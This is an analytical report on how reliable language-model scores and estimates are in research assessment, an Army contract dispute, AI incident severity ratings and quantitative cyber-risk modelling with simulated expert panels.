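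The standard prompt was "Score this journal article then stop", with an instruction to use no words. Some variants replaced "score" with "assess", "rate" or "grade", and others mentioned that the model would see only the title and abstract. The study averaged each article's ten scores and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and a human expert's scores. Among equivalent prompts that mentioned the title and abstract, the correlation ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Correlations were higher when the prompt left out this information, even though it was accurate.

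A difference of this size would have a modest effect on a funder that used the scores to screen applications. Suppose that the scores worked equally well for applications and that both the model's and the expert's scores followed bell curves. If the funder dropped the fifth of applications with the lowest model scores, then with the best of those wordings it would lose about 10% of the applications the expert scored in the top fifth, and with the worst it would lose 13%. Dropping a fifth at random would lose 20%. The weakness of all the correlations matters more here than the choice of wording.

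The correlation may be weak partly because of the human scores. One researcher scored all 2,780 articles, in fields from psychiatry to agriculture, and nobody could be equally expert in every field. The model may therefore have judged some articles better than the correlation suggests. A second expert's scores would help show how high a correlation is realistic.

The scores themselves were much less useful than the ranks. In one set of replies, Gemma gave 3* to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles (95%). It never gave 1* in more than 1.6 million requests. A university assessed this way would learn almost nothing about how much of its work was world-leading.

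Averaging repeated scores can still recover some information about rank. The study gives an example of four articles that deserve 4*, 3*, 2* and 1*. The model's most common score for each is 3*, but the averages over five runs are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. These averages put the articles in the correct order, although only one matches the correct score.

Allowing fractional scores generally improved the ranking too, although nearly all the human scores were whole numbers. With a prompt that allowed half points, Gemma gave exactly 3* to only 58% of the articles, so it could distinguish between more of them. Averaging across equivalent prompts also improved the correlation and left fewer articles without any score. Some prompts led the model to start writing a report instead of giving a number. The study cut off replies after ten tokens, so it could not extract a score from these reports, and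 for some articles this happened in all ten runs.

The best prompts for Gemma were almost the worst for a small ChatGPT model. They gave somewhat better results with two other models, and the wording made little difference for another two. The best prompt also depended on the model in the psychology essay study. Averaging over several prompts worked well for every model tested, so a funder could do that without first finding the best wording. To pick a single prompt instead, a funder would need human scores to choose it and a separate set to test it.

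### The Army contract suit

In July 2026, the contractor Trax International asked a US court to make the Army reevaluate bids for a contract worth about $450 million to provide mission support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army had chosen a rival bidder, Southwest Range Services. Trax alleges that the Army used an AI tool that hallucinated several times and made Trax's bid look weaker than it was (Washington Technology, *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, 2026). The suit had only just begun when the article appeared in August.

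The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews complaints about federal contracts, had denied an earlier protest by Trax in May. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) does not discuss AI in its analysis of the bids, but it shows how the Army compared them. Both bids received the top rating for mission capability, the most important criterion. The Army then looked at the particular strengths and weaknesses that its evaluators had listed:

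| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Significant strengths | 1 | 5 |
| Strengths | 4 | 4 |
| Weaknesses | 1 | 0 |
| Price, in millions | $420.0 | $449.4 |

The Army decided that Southwest Range's technical advantage was worth the extra $29.4 million. Trax claims that the Army's records do not show whether Southwest Range's strengths came from a human evaluator or an AI tool. If a model wrote or removed items on a list of strengths, a change between runs could affect a decision even if the overall ratings stayed the same.

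The Army admitted that it had assigned Trax's one weakness by mistake. GAO still denied the protest, because the official who chose the winner had not relied on that weakness when comparing the bids. To succeed, Trax had to show both that the evaluation contained errors and that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without them.

GAO also checked some of the disputed strengths against the bids. The Army had praised Southwest Range for planning to keep all the current staff, while Trax thought the bid promised to keep only 97%. GAO found that the 97% referred to the start of an earlier contract, and that the new bid did aim to keep everyone. Another strength was a simpler chain of command, which GAO confirmed by comparing the companies' organization charts. The documents supported both findings, so they would be right even if an AI tool had produced them.

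The suit could turn out differently if Trax shows that several important findings had no such support, but proof that the Army used AI would not by itself show that the findings were wrong. The case may also matter to other bidders, because the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations, according to *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision* (Robles, 2026). Agencies could avoid part of such disputes by recording which findings a model drafted, what text the model used, and who checked the findings.

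### Ranking aids, datasets and yes-or-no decisions

Whether a given amount of variation is harmless or serious depends on how the scores are used. If a funder uses scores only to decide which applications reviewers read first, a change in the model might move an application from 20th to 60th, but reviewers will still read it and can easily correct the order. The funder mainly needs to know whether the ranking is better than a random order and whether it consistently puts certain kinds of applicants last.

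This protection disappears if the funder rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of applications without reading them. Reviewers then see the weak applications the model let through but never the good ones it rejected. Sending reviewers a random sample of the rejected applications would show how many good ones the model misses. Without that check, the funder has no evidence that the filter works, even if reviewers are satisfied with the applications they receive.

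With a published dataset like the skills classification, there is no single decision to reverse. Random variation between runs matters little to researchers who average the scores over hundreds of occupations, but a single wrong link can matter to someone looking for the occupations that need one skill. The publisher cannot foresee every use, so it should release the spread between runs along with the scores, and ideally the results from a second model. Correcting an error in a later version helps new users but does not change studies already based on the old data. The 2023 job-exposure scores were still in circulation three years later.

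Stable totals do not mean that yes-or-no decisions about individual applicants are stable. If a second run changes 40 grants from "Yes" to "No" and another 40 from "No" to "Yes", the agency will report the same number of flags, but 80 applicants will have received a different answer. Running the prompt several times with different models would identify many of these cases, and a person could then read the full applications. That person needs the authority to overrule the model, which McDonald did not have in practice.

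Agreement between models would not be enough to justify a rejection either, since all of them might connect the plastics project to DEI if prompted to judge whether it relates "at all". Applicants need to know the criterion and the reason for the decision, and they need a chance to show that the reason does not fit their application.

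## AI risk estimates and incident severity ratings

Risk analysts also use language models to answer questions about AI that are harder to check than a grant application's score, which a reviewer can check by rereading the application. Some have models rate the severity of harms that AI systems have already caused, using incomplete news reports. Others ask models to estimate probabilities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a ransomware gang would succeed if it had a more capable AI system.

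### How the MIT tracker rates incidents

The AI Incident Database publicly collects reports of harm from AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 1,600 of these incidents and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the original design, which called Claude Sonnet twice per incident. The first call summarized the reports, listed the harms and classified the risk. The second call rated the severity of the listed harms without the reports, because commentary in them had led to misclassifications. A harm missing from the list is therefore unlikely to get a proper rating.

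The model rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It also assigns each incident to one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, which is a large gap on a five-point scale.

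### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, working only from the original reports and the instructions given to the model. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. The Initiative compared those labels with ratings from eight models, and used the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the human baseline.

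| Classification | Ratings compared | Models against the human baseline, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several at or above it |
| Cause | 30 | All eight above it |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most close to it |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Some about one incident below it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Clearly below it, four worse than chance |

The human baseline for severity was low, with a weighted kappa of only 0.31 between the two reviewers (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model can therefore agree with the reviewers as well as they agree with each other and still be a poor guide to how serious an incident was.

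The comparison also favors the models, as comparisons with average human scores do, because it measures how well the two reviewers agree with each other but how well each model agrees with the consensus. A fairer comparison would also measure how well a third reviewer agrees with the consensus.

On the EU AI Act levels, the reviewers' kappa was 0.56, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B all had negative values, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. With only ten incidents, a negative value can easily be an accident. Suppose the reviewers and a model each put five incidents at one level and five at the next. Kappa is 0.2 if they agree on six incidents and −0.2 if they agree on four. All four models were also scored against the same ten labels, so their results are not independent evidence. The pilot is good evidence that the models did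 poorly on these levels, but not that any particular model is worse than chance.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has nevertheless used these levels to report that 3% of incidents fall in the unacceptable category and 35% in the high-risk one. When a category is rare, even a small error rate can make much of its count wrong. In a collection of 1,600 incidents, 3% is 48. If the model wrongly marked as unacceptable 2% of the incidents that don't belong in that category, about 30 of the 48 would be mistakes.

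The pilot also ran each model three times per incident. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its classification 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the three models that exceeded the human baseline on severity by the widest margins.

### Rewriting the prompt on the same ten incidents

The Initiative then tried to improve the EU AI Act ratings. It had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where their ratings differed from the reviewers', and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The Initiative tested each clarification separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications.

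The clarifications were written in response to mistakes on these ten incidents, so they may work less well on others. Picking the best of several prompts also favors lucky ones. A prompt that is right 60% of the time overall has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten incidents right. If six such prompts had independent results, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 67%. Results on the same ten incidents are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but choosing the best model as well would raise it again.

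Even without any tuning, ten incidents are too few for a precise result. If a model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. With 200 new incidents, it would be about 6 points.

The Initiative acknowledges the problem and plans a larger study, with a set of human-reviewed incidents held out for testing. It also intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model and prompt. Reclassifying everything is sensible because a change of model partway through could otherwise look like a change in incident severity.

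One of the tracker's own pages, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the main page says no systematic validation is complete. The second statement describes the evidence better. Both pages advise treating trends as only indicative.

### Incident ratings as public data

According to the Initiative, the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used the tracker's ratings, though Time noted that the approach was not yet fully validated. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 severity ratings from the tracker as data.

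The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor to inform AI policy. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, GPT-4o determines whether a news event counts as an incident, and o3-mini rates its severity from three articles. Severity is rated when the event is added, so the rating may not reflect deaths or corrections reported later. The methodology gives no figures for how well these ratings agree with people's.

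Narrower questions may be easier to rate. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku rated incidents of injury from autonomous vehicles and harm from chatbots. Its average agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between human raters. Each average comes from only three to six pairs of raters, so the study presents the results as a basic check, not as proof that the model rates as well as a person.

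Disagreement among models can at least show which incidents need a closer look. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents, mostly software security flaws, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of low confidence. A tracker could first send human reviewers the incidents its models disagree on, along with a random sample of the others.

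### From benchmark scores to the cost of cyberattacks

People can compare a rating of a past incident with what they know about it, but SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses language models to help estimate how much damage cybercriminals could do with AI systems that may not exist yet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

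Each model calculates risk as a product:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step:

probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving between its computers. The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, using past cases, published statistics and expert advice.

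They then linked each factor to the more relevant of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, they picked five tasks from its benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. They asked experts what the factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve. The five answers show how the factor changes as the AI's benchmark score rises.

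Neither benchmark measures some of the skills involved, such as manipulating people, so experts had to guess at those skills from success at hacking tasks. BountyBench also has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A human expert checked the order of some tasks. Language-model scores therefore influenced the results even where people supplied the estimates.

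Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert estimated ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

This takes too long to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five cybersecurity experts, each with a different background and way of reasoning. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

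A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. In each of many runs, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplied the values to get an annual damage figure. The spread of these figures reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the spread probably understates risk when rare attacks can be extremely costly.

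### How a factor of two grows

Suppose one analyst expects 10 gangs to launch 200 attacks each per year, with a 5% chance of success and $100,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If another analyst doubles all four numbers, the expected damage is $160 million a year, or 16 times as much.

Errors grow more slowly if they are independent. If each of the four factors is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, some errors cancel, and the typical combined error is about a factor of 4:

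- errors in the same direction: 2ⁿ, or 2⁴ = 16
- independent errors: about 2^√n, or 2² = 4

Personas that run on the same language model probably err in the same direction on many factors, so their errors may be closer to the first case. Small errors also compound over many steps. If an expert makes each of eight step probabilities 10% too high, the overall probability of success will be more than double what it should be (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

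Multiplying the factors also leaves out how they affect each other. If attacks became more likely to succeed, more criminals might launch them, and the damage would be higher than the model predicts. The cyber models also assume that defenses stay the same, and better defenses would make the damage lower than predicted.

### Human and simulated cybersecurity experts

Murray and colleagues compared estimates from people and simulated experts in the ransomware scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of how much AI would increase total damage was, in some cases, more than ten times the simulated one.

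Modest differences can produce such a gap. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attacks per attacker and damage were each 55% lower than the humans', their total would be about one-eleventh as large, even if the probabilities were identical.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Nine of the 43 people invited took part, and one of them gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently having overlooked it. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the question stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. They also differed less from one another than the humans did, which could mean that five personas on one model don't provide five independent opinions.

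In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the reduction came from the width of their ranges. For quantities, the method calculates the average like this:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the no-AI estimate for a quantity has a lowest value of 50, a most likely value of 100 and a highest value of 1,000. Its average is about 242. A simulated expert who thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 110, but gives a range of only 80 to 150, produces an average of about 112. The calculated average falls by more than half even though the expert predicted an increase.

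Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that requires caution, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on one language model, and a different model might change which scenario looks most dangerous.

### A Delphi panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Fritz had contributed to SaferAI's cyber models. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give independent estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their estimates. A three-round study usually takes three to four months.

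In the automated version, one language model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each gives an estimate and a written reason. The model then acts as mediator and summarizes the main arguments and the spread of estimates, and the experts answer again:

estimate in round r = model(question, evidence, persona, feedback from round r − 1)

Because the true risks are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid one AI agent's result on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. The correlations between predicted and actual success rates were between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two frontier models they tested:

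| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error of the two panels, in points | Average error when guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models evidently used prior information about the agents rather than just guessing, since the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. They did not seem to be reproducing memorized results, because their errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without seeing the other agents' results.

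But the BountyBench figure overstates how well the panels could tell agents apart. Agents are much better at fixing vulnerabilities than at finding them, so guessing the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

These tests also used only one round of estimates, so they don't show whether the feedback helps. And predicting a missing score from about 20 similar ones is much easier than predicting how criminals will behave. Even on CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and questions about future AI always require this kind of extrapolation.

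### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one of them, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. The panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, both less than the difference between the two panels.

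SaferAI's ransomware scenario was harder. The simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not always on counts. These are the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest task, with the product of the two rows added:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
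| Total attacks | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The choice between two leading models changes the estimated number of attacks by a factor of 19. Murray and colleagues found that experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more conservative than people, but Opus 4.1 was far less conservative. Analysts therefore have no general rule for correcting such estimates.

In the third study, experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, compared with 120 from the experts. Models can therefore agree with each other and still differ from experts by nearly a factor of two. For 2300, the models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

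### The ambiguous ransom question

One of the largest gaps in the ransomware study arose from different starting figures. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, 30% of that amount.

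The lower figure, $165,000, was a reasonable answer given the wording. If a risk model already multiplies by the share of victims who pay, using $165,000 counts that share twice. If the model does not, using $550,000 overstates the damage by a factor of more than three.

Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that the question's wording explained much of the gap between the models' ransom estimates and people's. When they reworded the question to ask for the average among victims who pay, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Opus 4.1 still predicted larger ransoms than people did for the most capable AI.

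The feedback round made the problem worse on the Opus panel. After seeing the others' answers, the one persona that had used the intended figure lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it was "an outlier on the high side". The panel's agreement increased because this persona abandoned a good answer.

### Personas or different models

The choice of language model had more effect than the choice of persona, even though personas are meant to provide the variety of a human panel. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, compared with 4.8 points for the same persona on different models. After feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

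A panel can therefore look almost unanimous even though another model would give a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread. Five personas on each of three models would be more informative than fifteen on one.

### Whether reruns make the estimates easier to audit

Lorenz and Fritz argue that using language models is cheap and also lets anyone with the prompts repeat an assessment, remove a piece of evidence, reword a question or switch models, and see what changes. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. When they added newer observations to the sea-level study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening a human panel for each such question would be impractical.

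The ransom question illustrates what this makes possible, but also how much an audit can miss. The researchers had human answers for comparison, which most users would not have. The Opus panel's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000, which appeared only in the model's longer reasoning. For the number of attackers, both panels gave much the same reasons for estimates that differed more than sixfold, so reading the reasons could not settle which estimate was better.

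Because reruns are inexpensive, a company can also easily try different configurations until one gives a low estimate, just as researchers can try different analyses until one gives a significant result. An auditor would need a record of every run, and preferably the right to choose some of the configurations.

Rerunning a model also cannot show that its estimates are right. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that benchmark predictions, responses to evidence and agreement with experts provide only partial validation. If the models and the experts have read the same threat reports, they may agree because they share mistaken assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the high correlations with human estimates as promising and recommends using simulated experts only in a structured process. But a high correlation does not show that the estimates are at the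 right level, which matters as much as their order when they are multiplied together.

### Use by regulators and developers

Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm, for example by requiring safeguards when a model's predicted annual damage exceeds a certain amount. With present methods, whether an AI system is over the limit could depend on which language model produces the estimates. If each attack in the ransomware example caused an average of $10,000 in damage, counting failed attacks as zero, the total would be about $84 million a year with GPT-5.1's estimates and $1.6 billion with Opus 4.1's.

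There is no documented case of a regulator or AI developer basing a decision on SaferAI's estimates, on Scalable Delphi or on the MIT tracker's ratings. The OECD's monitor comes closest to official use, because the OECD is a public body and publishes the ratings as evidence for policy discussions. But that is different from a rule that takes effect when a score passes a threshold.
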